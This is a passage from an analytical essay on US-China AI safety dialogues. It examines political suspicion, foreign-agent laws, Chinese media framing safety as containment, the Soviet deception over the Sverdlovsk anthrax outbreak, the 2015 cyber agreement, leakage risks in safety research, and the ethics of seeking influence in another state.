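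Iranian officials had some reason to suspect that Esfandiari's conferences were part of an effort to change the regime. In 2006 the Bush administration had openly asked Congress for $75 million to promote democracy in Iran. The conferences had nothing to do with regime change, but an intelligence officer in Tehran had little reason to distinguish one Washington institution from another. A sponsor of AI dialogues with China should expect the same suspicion if it or its government also funds political opposition there, and keeping the budgets separate would do little to allay it.

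### Foreign-agent laws in Russia

Since 2012, Russia has required organisations that take foreign money and engage in loosely defined "political activity" to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that suggests spying in Russian. Later amendments extended the label to individuals, and since December 2022 officials have needed to show only "foreign influence", not foreign money. A separate 2015 law allows prosecutors to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable". Russians who keep working with it then risk fines and, if they persist, prison.

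Much of the effect comes from organisations closing before they are forced to. The MacArthur Foundation, an American funder that had supported Russian scholars since the early 1990s, closed its Moscow office in 2015 after Russian legislators proposed investigating it as undesirable. The Dynasty Foundation, which paid for science in Russia, shut down that summer after the justice ministry called it a foreign agent. Its money came from a Russian businessman, Dmitry Zimin, but he kept it in accounts abroad. Young Russian physicists lost a source of grants when it closed.

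China controls foreign support more through permission than through labels. A law in force since 2017 puts foreign nonprofits under police supervision and requires those that open an office to find an official Chinese sponsor. This gives the authorities a great deal of control, but it also reduces uncertainty. A scientist who attends a meeting co-hosted by Shanghai AI Laboratory can reasonably assume that the authorities have approved it. But approval isn't a guarantee, since it didn't protect Soros's fund.

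### Experiments on foreign criticism and endorsement

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people who dislike a foreign government turn against whatever it supports. In survey experiments in China, described in *Hostile Forces* (2022), the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones showed some respondents foreign criticism of human rights in their country and compared them with respondents who saw none. The criticism could make people more satisfied with the state of their rights, especially when it came from the United States and looked like an attack on China. Criticism from a less hostile source backfired less.

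Gruffydd-Jones also found that the Party publicises some foreign criticism in Chinese state media instead of censoring it all. It does this above all when the critic is a geopolitical rival, because the source makes the criticism easier to dismiss.

For *Anti-Americanism, Authoritarian Politics, and Attitudes about Women's Representation* (2015), Sarah Bush and Amaney Jamal surveyed a nationally representative sample in Jordan and told some respondents, chosen at random, that the United States supported women's participation in politics. Across the sample as a whole, this endorsement did not reduce support for women in politics, even though many Jordanians had a low opinion of the United States. Reactions seemed to depend more on how people felt about their own government.

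An experiment in Lebanon helps reconcile these results. Daniel Corstange and Nikolay Marinov found in *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections* (2012) that foreign messages polarised opinion when they backed one side in an election, but not when they supported the electoral process. A foreign scientist who says that AI models need safety tests is roughly in the position of the Americans in Jordan, while a foreign executive who says China should fall behind for everyone's safety is much more like the critics in Gruffydd-Jones's experiments.

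Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on AI. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving Chinese respondents the same proposal for safety tests and attributing it at random to Tsinghua University, the United Nations or an American company.

Even that would be weak evidence about officials. Unlike survey respondents, they could lose a promotion for agreeing with a foreigner, so surveys may understate the harm among the people who matter most for policy. Surveys may also overstate the harm among Chinese experts, who often know their foreign colleagues personally and can tell them apart from a hostile government. The findings on state media are more useful because editors at Party newspapers are part of the system that dialogues try to influence. Their choices suggest that an AI proposal will get hostile publicity when its sponsor is a plausible enemy.

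### Chinese claims that AI safety is containment

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei asked leading laboratories to slow down and urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on Chinese companies that copy American models. This made the essay easy for Chinese editors to attack. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed tabloid called the essay part of a "silent AI Cold War" and said its true agenda was to curb China's development. The tabloid was unfair about Amodei's motives, but he had connected safety with export controls by calling for both in the same essay.

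The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risks of "loss of control" in AI development around the world. It thus acknowledged the danger that worries the American safety community and used it to argue for giving China a larger role.

Global Times continued its attacks all week. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who believed that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. On that view, no American opinion about the speed of AI could be sincere. A longer article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), stressed commercial motives instead. It pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares, but acknowledged that "legitimate safety concerns" deserved a global discussion. Many Americans doubted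 the executives for the same reasons. SCSP notes that Donald Trump, by contrast, denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

State media reflect what the Party wants people to read, so the reaction of Chinese engineers may be more informative. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely that September. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with him, and several business news sites covered the post sympathetically.

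Zhang's conclusion casts doubt on the hope that contact builds trust. She argues that the Chinese engineers with the closest and most nuanced contact with the American AI community are starting to think that community is driven only by hostility to China. These engineers read American papers and meet Americans at conferences. Many had assumed that the two sides shared a love of technology and a practical interest in business, and were furious to learn that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

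Her evidence is one popular post, the comments on it and some conversations, so it can't show how common the view is. Liu himself expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year, and he fears a future in which a tiny minority controls the best systems. He compares AI development to an arms race that he has no choice but to join. If the proposal did not come from Anthropic, a Chinese safety expert could agree with him on nearly all of this.

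The damage so far seems limited to proposals that would preserve an American lead. Two days after Amodei's essay, China's cybersecurity standards committee published the third version of its safety framework, which covers loss of control. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed its warning that AI could endanger human survival. The talk of containment had already begun, and it apparently stopped neither publication. But any Chinese expert will now find it harder to recommend a general slowdown without sounding like Amodei. That may be a small loss, since China's planners would very likely have opposed a slowdown whoever suggested it.

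Even a friendly proposal can raise the same suspicion. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see deals like Plan A as a covert way to contain its rise. Plan A is an American scenario in which the United States and China declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029.

### Limits on contact set by both governments

In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials feared the experts might reveal China's progress in AI, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and other technology centres issued warnings rather than a formal ban, according to GZERO Media (2025).

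The reported reasons had nothing to do with safety research. The advice evidently didn't apply to every country or expert, since Yao and Zhang Yaqin flew to London for an IDAIS meeting in April 2026. But an unwritten warning is hard to interpret. A cautious laboratory director could refuse to attend a safety workshop in California because of it, and the organisers would never learn whether anyone had forbidden the trip.

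Companies have become harder to reach inside China as well. In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first visit of this kind in seven years. Its members met Chinese officials and think tank experts, but China's biggest technology companies would not see them (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Observers took this as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy. The companies also had good reasons of their own to refuse, since the commission studies China as a security problem and its members arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Their refusal therefore shows little about how they would treat safety researchers.

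The dispute over NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, affected far more people. On 23 March 2026 its organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad US government sanctions database. This appeared to bar papers from dozens of Chinese organisations, including Huawei. Earlier conferences had applied a much narrower list, which the US Treasury often uses against drug traffickers and militants.

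The China Association for Science and Technology, China's largest federation of scientists and engineers, responded on 27 March. In its *Statement* (2026), it stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend NeurIPS and said papers there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own project grants. The conference reversed its rule later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

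The federation still kept its penalties in place. A Chinese scientist who had helped to run past conferences told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Nobody had threatened to arrest them. A legal error in San Diego that lasted four days had made the routine decision to submit a paper feel like a test of loyalty.

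American researchers are nervous too. A computer scientist at New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether to give talks at Chinese universities. Others blamed visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration against economic espionage that mainly ended up targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. One analysis of 1.4 million publications found that US-Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019. Safety research depends on the same conferences and visas, so these limits harm it too, even though neither government was targeting it.

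### Who has suffered and who has gained

China's best-known safety experts have so far come to no visible harm. Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Fu Ying have all signed joint statements with foreigners, and they still hold their posts. Zhou Bowen took part in an IDAIS meeting and later became chair of an official working group on safety standards. The leadership would hardly have let *People's Daily* interview Zeng about superintelligence in 2026 if it thought these contacts were disloyal.

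This evidence has two gaps. First, outsiders would probably hear about the arrest of a famous scientist, but they wouldn't hear about a university that refused a travel request or passed someone over for promotion. Second, researchers who expected trouble would have stayed at home, as Soros's applicants did, and would not appear in any list of participants.

Foreign recognition has helped some of these experts. Yao owes much of his prestige to the Turing Award, which an American society gave him in 2000 while he was at Princeton. Zeng served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The founders of CnAISDA could offer their government a place it wanted among the foreign safety institutes, partly because those institutes already knew them. All of them were eminent before they joined any AI safety dialogue, so the dialogues probably added only a little to their standing.

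Whether foreign recognition helps or harms a Chinese expert depends partly on who gives it. Beijing wants the UN to lead on AI rules, so a UN appointment helps the expert at home, and a scientific prize is hard to portray as interference. Praise from an American company that lobbies for chip controls would be much less welcome, and an endorsement from the US government could be worse. Sponsors who want to help a Chinese expert may do better to keep their names out of the publicity, provided the expert and the authorities know who is paying.

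A senior scientist who attends an approved meeting currently appears to face very little risk of prison. That risk would rise if relations broke down or one of the scientists' protectors fell from power, and either would come with little warning. Junior researchers and small private organisations such as Concordia AI are more exposed because they lack the protection of a Turing Award or praise from the leadership. If a doctoral student politely declines an invitation to a safety workshop, the organiser can't tell from the reply whether the student was busy or a supervisor disapproved.

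## Can the rival turn the same contacts to its own ends?

It can, and the Soviet Union did. In the 1980s, Soviet health officials used scientific meetings to give American biologists a false account of an accident at a military laboratory, and some distinguished biologists believed them. A rival can also use talks to delay changes it dislikes, pick up technical knowledge or influence policy in the democracies. There is much less evidence of any of this in AI dialogues, though some of it would be hard to detect.

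### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. The British draft had included verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it, according to a lecture from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The year before, four senior Soviet scientists had written to the Party's Central Committee to propose new weapons based on genetic engineering. They seem to have mainly wanted funding for molecular biology, but their proposal led to a huge weapons programme. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) told Congress that before defecting in 1992 he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities at Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm.

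Managers hid the purpose of the work from most of the people doing it. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the weapons were for attack. Others heard that the research was defensive. When the convention came into force in 1975, *Pravda* reported the news but omitted the articles containing the ban.

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 km east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed meat from sick animals. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

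Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, asked for years to discuss it with Soviet experts. In 1986 the secretary-general of Pugwash helped him get an invitation, and he spent four days in Moscow with four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In April 1988 three Soviet doctors came to the United States, including Pyotr Burgasov, who had directed the response as deputy health minister. The MacArthur Foundation supported their tour, and they spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists at the National Academy of Sciences and two other institutions. They gave a detailed account of contaminated cattle feed and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. In his article *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published that September, Meselson called their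 account "plausible and consistent with what is known" from earlier outbreaks.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, had heard two of the same doctors in October 1986, when he visited Moscow with a group from the National Academy. In a memo, Lederberg (1986) wrote that they left him "in very little doubt" that they had treated an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. They met at an institute run by Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the four scientists who had proposed the new weapons in 1971. Ovchinnikov was away in Europe, but a man from the defence ministry sat silently through the whole meeting. The Americans were dealing with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the health ministry, both of which Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists among the bodies that provided cover for weapons work.

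Meselson kept asking to visit the city, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he got permission. His team went in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a list of families who had received compensation, interviews with relatives, gravestones, and pathologists' autopsy notes. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at the military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records from an archive in Colorado showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, two days before the first patients fell ill. The patients had breathed in spores that escaped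 from the laboratory.

The earlier contacts helped a little with this. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors Meselson met in 1986, became a co-author of the paper. But most of the truth came out in other ways. Boris Yeltsin had already said in May 1992 that the KGB admitted a military cause. Defectors revealed the wider programme, beginning in October 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in May 1990. When Alibek brought the foreign ministry a draft reply, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told Alibek he knew none of it was true.

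The contacts did not create the weapons programme, and the US government never accepted the story about the meat. Contact with these scientists also had some value later. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that Americans who worked with former Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War thought the relationships might help stop weapons knowledge from spreading.

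In the late 1960s Washington ran its own deception, feeding Moscow false hints of a secret American biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped work on such weapons, although CISSM finds no mention of the deception in the available Politburo documents.

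An honest participant in AI dialogues can still pass on a lie. Yampolskaya told Lederberg that she had no idea the epidemic was politically sensitive until the meeting with Meselson. She had treated patients without needing to be told where the spores came from. A Chinese computer scientist may likewise know nothing about what the army does with AI, so foreigners learn little about military work by judging whether he is sincere. They would do better to look for evidence his government doesn't control, as Meselson eventually did with wind data. Open Chinese models provide some such evidence because anyone can download and test them, but outsiders can't do this with models that a company or the army keeps to itself.

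### Stalling and the 2015 cyber agreement

Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that expects China to use AI talks to avoid acting. Long negotiations preserve the status quo, and taking part lets a government look responsible while it holds off binding rules. Kimmel adds that the United States may have the same motives. Even when governments reach an agreement, it can be useless in a crisis. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

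The agreement on commercial hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 is a good test of this worry. Each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. American officials held back sanctions they had been preparing against Chinese companies that profited from such theft, so China gained something immediately in return for a promise about its future behaviour.

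In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported a steep drop in computer break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the army and American criminal charges against Chinese officers. By November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

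Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points to its use of the word "intent". Spying for national security was still allowed, so an American who caught a Chinese hacker inside a company's network also had to show that the hacker meant to help a competitor. Neither government trusted the other to judge that. An AI agreement against "reckless" development would have the same weakness.

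This looks only partly like stalling. The United States probably got a year or two of reduced theft, though some of that reduction would have happened anyway, and the threat of sanctions seems to have contributed more to it than the talks did. The United States could also have imposed the sanctions later.

Unofficial experts have no sanctions to withhold, so a Track 2 dialogue can stall policy only if a government decides to wait for it. The nuclear dialogue of 2004–2019 came closest to this when China used it as an excuse to avoid official talks. There is little sign of this in AI so far. In November 2026, while the new official dialogue was getting under way, Washington tightened its chip controls. It also signed an agreement with nine allies to secure the AI supply chain against China, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. The one faint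 hint to the contrary is that American officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models instead of restricting it, partly because restrictions might anger Beijing.

Talks can also be worth having even if the other side concedes nothing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials believe Washington learns from AI safety talks where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. They are probably right, but China's security services can expect to learn the same things about the United States.

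### What safety research can give away

Some safety research makes AI more capable. Developers train models on human feedback to make them behave well, which also makes them more useful and easier to sell. Testing can have a similar effect. To find out how much harm a model could do, an evaluator must first get its best performance out of it, and may discover a better way to use it. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products.

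*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of work for this kind of danger, based on whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
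|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a developer used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of what a model can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software or computers | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

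They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification checks a claim one side has already made, so the two sides can agree beforehand on what an inspector will see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory but limited how sharp their cameras could be.

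Verification has its own dangers. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its locks and guards. A rival that helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Many participants in the dialogues, including Xiao Qian and Zhou Bowen, want to cooperate on evaluations, but sharing some of these tests could help a rival. A test of whether a model gives biased answers reveals little. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about making one, and also gives a developer who wants a dangerous model a way to measure progress. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a power grid, researchers would need to know where the grid is weak. Rivals can avoid some of these risks by sharing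 methods and results but not the questions, or by running the test in a secure system that hides the questions. The second approach was still at an early stage in 2025.

These ratings are judgments, not counts of actual leaks. Two of the researchers also have a stake in cooperation because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The paper came out in April 2025, before models became so good at finding security flaws, so its rating for evaluations now looks a little generous on hacking.

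Dialogues are also a small channel for technical knowledge compared with joint research and corporate laboratories. Since 2017 American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country. In 1998 Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing, whose first head later founded the Chinese AI developer 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory invented a way to train much deeper neural networks, which helped both American and Chinese companies. A three-day meeting with a rule against technical detail, which Guest and colleagues recommend, could hardly pass on as much as that laboratory did.

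Fear of leaks also does harm, as when the American exchange with China's weapons laboratories ended after the Cox Report. In the early 1960s, by contrast, the United States shared the basic design of its electronic warhead locks with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had them.

### Chinese experts in Washington and San Francisco

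Anyone who hopes to influence debate in Beijing should expect Chinese experts to take part in debate in Washington. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke alongside Max Tegmark and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. All four thought that humans could plausibly lose control of advanced AI and that governments were doing too little about it, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

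Xue directs that institute, which is part of Tsinghua University, so this is one speaker's own account. It names no member of Congress besides Sanders. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks. He also said the real competition is over who can build the most capable and safest systems, not between countries. That view suits a country that is behind and wants chip controls lifted, but it may still be right.

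In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private conference in Berkeley. Politico first reported the visit on 18 November. Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Concordia's leaders said they had discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international efforts to slow development of the most powerful systems. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

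At about this time, two Republican congressmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were investigating American companies that use Chinese AI models. Their inquiry was not about Concordia's visit.

China's foreign ministry rejected a slowdown in September, and in October Concordia, a Beijing group, was discussing one with American engineers. This could roughly fit a Chinese government that wanted only the Americans to slow down, but it could also mean that Concordia sincerely wanted both countries to slow down and disagreed with its own government. What Concordia tells Chinese developers would help settle the question, because if it presses them to slow down too, it becomes hard to argue that the aim is to slow only the Americans.

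The Soviet Union's peace organisations are an example of directed influence. The World Peace Council presented itself as an independent international movement, but most of its money came from Moscow and it defended the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In West Germany, the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980 called on the government to refuse new American nuclear missiles, made no similar demand about the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, and collected several million signatures. One of the groups behind it, the German Peace Union, depended on secret money from East Germany.

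Most of the people who signed were not working for the East. They lived where missiles would land in a war, so they had good reason of their own to object. The campaign also failed to stop the American missiles, which the West German parliament approved in November 1983. That year the FBI reported that the Soviets had tried to influence the American nuclear freeze campaign but did not control it.

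Moscow did not tolerate the same activity at home. When a small independent group in Moscow called for trust between the superpowers in 1982, the authorities put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital. Chinese AI experts are in a different position, since the Party's own publications have carried warnings like Zeng's to domestic readers. Beijing does not seem to be promoting abroad a fear that it forbids at home, although it rejects the slowdown that some people think should follow.

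Directed influence differs from open argument in that the speaker takes instructions from a government and hides it. American law on foreign agents is based on a similar idea, since it covers people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal. Xue advises China's cabinet, and his American listeners should know that. But he spoke under his own name, at a public meeting, at a senator's invitation. A speaker's nationality doesn't show whether he is following instructions. Tegmark and Krueger made much the same case as Zeng on the same afternoon, and Chinese influence isn't needed to explain their views.

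There is also no evidence that the meeting changed American policy. Sanders had called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, four months before the Chinese scholars came to Washington.

### Accusations and false comfort at home

Participants from democracies rarely risk prison for attending a dialogue, but they can lose influence. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a study suggesting that the Soviets were exploiting the Western scientists who attended the Pugwash conferences. In October 1982 Ronald Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of a nuclear freeze. His remark was unfair to most freeze supporters, but it was easier to believe because Soviet front organisations did exist.

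Donald Trump has described efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. That accusation could be made against Americans who have never met a Chinese scientist, but someone who has spent a week drafting a joint statement with one is an easier target. Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that outsiders might see participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, and that officials might treat a meeting as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. They suggest inviting people from other countries so that the meeting looks less like a private negotiation between Americans and Chinese. This would probably help with officials who are merely uneasy, but it won't do much against a politician who gains from the accusation.

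False comfort is the more serious danger, because it can affect people who took no part in the contacts. The Federation of American Scientists published Meselson's 1988 article with an editorial that called the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited" and accused the government of repeating the charges without addressing the evidence against them. But the government was right about Sverdlovsk, and if it had accepted this criticism, it would have eased its pressure on the largest biological weapons programme in history.

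Lederberg made the same mistake about the outbreak but gave better advice. He thought it "extremely imprudent" to continue citing the epidemic as a violation, but also wrote that a military weapons facility might well exist near Sverdlovsk regardless of what caused the deaths. He wanted Washington to keep demanding answers about such places and to test the new Soviet openness by asking for an inspection. A government can treat AI dialogues the same way. If Chinese scientists report that their companies test models carefully, the government has reason to ask for the results but not to postpone work on cyber defences.

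Officials who ignored the scientists had few better sources. American intelligence about the Soviet programme was sparse and often unreliable in the 1970s, and it improved only a little in the 1980s. Even Mikhail Gorbachev could not rely on what he was told. In May 1990 the Party secretary in charge of the defence industry sent him a memo about the programme that, according to CISSM, was partly disinformation.

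## Is it legitimate to seek influence inside another state?

Seeking influence inside another state is usually legitimate, provided the influence is open persuasion and the people it reaches are free to ignore it. International law prohibits states from coercing each other but allows them to argue. Most moral objections to foreign influence also concern force, pressure or deception. Secretly backing one side of another country's debate is much harder to defend, and even in an open dialogue, careless organisers can wrong the local participants.

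### Coercion and the non-intervention principle

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) bars states from intervening in one another's affairs "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever", which, taken literally, might rule out even a conference. But the same text calls on states to cooperate in science and technology, and its more specific bans cover coercion, armed force and the financing of violent subversion.

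In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The International Court of Justice (1986) ruled on that support and clarified that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state has the right to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States had said it wanted to change Nicaragua's policies and behaviour, not overthrow its government. The judges thought this made no difference, because the United States was supporting an armed group in order to coerce Nicaragua. The organiser of an AI dialogue may also want to change a government's policies, but that aim alone is not unlawful.

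A Chinese official can reject a foreign scientist's case for safety tests without penalty, so the scientist is not coercing the official. Lawyers have hesitated to call even much more aggressive conduct coercive. Cibralic (2024), in *Influence, War, and Ethics*, reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations, did not think that interfering in an election through social media was coercive.

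Secret funding is harder to classify because scholars have long disagreed about what counts as intervention (Damrosch 1989, *Politics Across Borders*). The narrow definition covers only dictatorial interference backed by force, while the broader one can include economic pressure, propaganda and infiltration. Between 1948 and 1968, the United States spent $65 million on Italian elections, mostly through the CIA. The money didn't force anyone to vote a particular way, so the spending would be lawful under the narrow definition but probably not under the broad one.

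The Nicaragua judgment doesn't settle the matter. The court held that merely paying the contras was intervention, though not a use of force. But the contras were an armed group, and the judges did not consider secret payments to a peaceful party or a think tank. Governments often fund foreign politicians, but this practice doesn't do much to settle it either, because they tend to hide the funding rather than claim a right to do it, and the court gave weight to the legal reasons states offered for their conduct.

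Beijing has good reason to prefer the broad view, because it has promoted mutual non-interference since the 1950s as one of its Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. A Chinese official may therefore sincerely object to a foreign programme that most Western lawyers would consider permissible. The programme may also break Chinese law.

### A voice for people at risk

Someone in Lagos or Lyon can't vote in the United States or influence the Chinese government, but could die in an accident caused by an AI system from either country. Many democratic theorists think that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) calls this a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, and notes that it often conflicts with the standard view of who should be included in democratic decisions.

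Applying the principle fully would have odd consequences. *All-Affected Principle* recounts that a Latin American friend of the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections. Critics also object that almost everything affects somebody. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the principle's supporters don't explain well enough what is wrong with being affected. This is a good objection to giving foreigners a vote on, say, Chinese industrial subsidies, but it is much weaker against people who face a risk of death and ask only to be heard.

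Some legal scholars think governments already have a duty to listen to foreigners. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argues that states must consider foreigners' interests and give a voice to those their policies affect. He also argues that states should accommodate those interests when they lose nothing by it and, in a catastrophe, even when they lose something. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, thinks the opinion supports much of his theory. But the opinion concerned greenhouse gases, so it is weak support for a duty to listen to foreigners about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that the precautionary principle may apply to AI, in which case a state should not ignore a potential catastrophe just because its probability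 is uncertain.

Benvenisti insists that his theory does not entitle anyone to intervene and mainly limits powerful countries. An American who relies on it to justify speaking in Beijing must also accept that Chinese people have a claim to be heard in Washington, where the government oversees the companies with the most capable models.

### Tilting another country's politics

The main argument on the other side is that a political community should settle its own affairs, even badly. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks outsiders should tolerate other societies unless they violate very basic moral standards, and he counts propaganda campaigns and public condemnation as forms of intolerance. Rafanelli, in *Climate Activism Across Borders*, replies that outsiders respect people's right to live by their own values when they try to persuade them, because nothing changes unless those people agree.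 She ranks foreign influence by how much control it exerts. Her examples have rough equivalents in AI:

| Control | Rafanelli's example | A possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | NATO's use of force in Libya in 2011 | Bombing a Chinese data centre |
| High | Loans to countries in crisis during the 1980s, on condition that they adopted free-market reforms | Cutting off essential medicines until Beijing slows AI development |
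| Slight | A 2006 US trade deal with Oman that required labour reforms | Selling China more chips in return for compulsory safety tests |
| None | An Indian research group that publishes arguments about climate justice | Presenting test results at a dialogue |

Two of her conditions are hard to meet in China. She defends persuasion when it addresses the population or a sufficiently representative government. Dialogues reach a few experts and, through them, unelected leaders. If the dialogues succeed, the Chinese public will not have agreed to the result. But the public did not choose the existing AI policy either, and a test for biological misuse would barely restrict anyone's freedom.

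Rafanelli's other condition is that foreign influence must not lead to more intolerance inside the country. China's internet regulator uses its safety rules to control political speech, so foreign experts who help it gain power over developers could also be helping it to censor. Requiring developers to test whether a model can help design a pathogen is fairly safe in this respect. But an organiser should be reluctant to recommend requiring them to search users' conversations for dangerous requests, however useful that might be against terrorists, because it could help the regulator censor.

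Jens David Ohlin, an American law professor, bases his objection on who is speaking. He argues that the Russians who posed as Americans online before the 2016 election threatened to replace the people's will with that of outsiders. Cibralic thinks the deception was the real wrong, since an American who pretends to be someone else can mislead voters too. Ideas are also hard to sort by nationality once people at home adopt them. Chinese and Western scientists drafted the IDAIS red lines together, so it would be difficult to say which country the red lines came from.

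People can manipulate others with true statements as well as with deception. Cibralic borrows a definition of manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in someone's thinking to steer their decisions towards the manipulator's ends. An organiser who wanted to alarm Chinese participants could show them only the most frightening test results. *Manipulation in Politics* describes manipulation as useful to autocrats but a serious problem for democracies, because it seems to undermine the consent that makes democratic governments legitimate. A democracy that manipulated foreigners would be using a method it condemns in its own politics.

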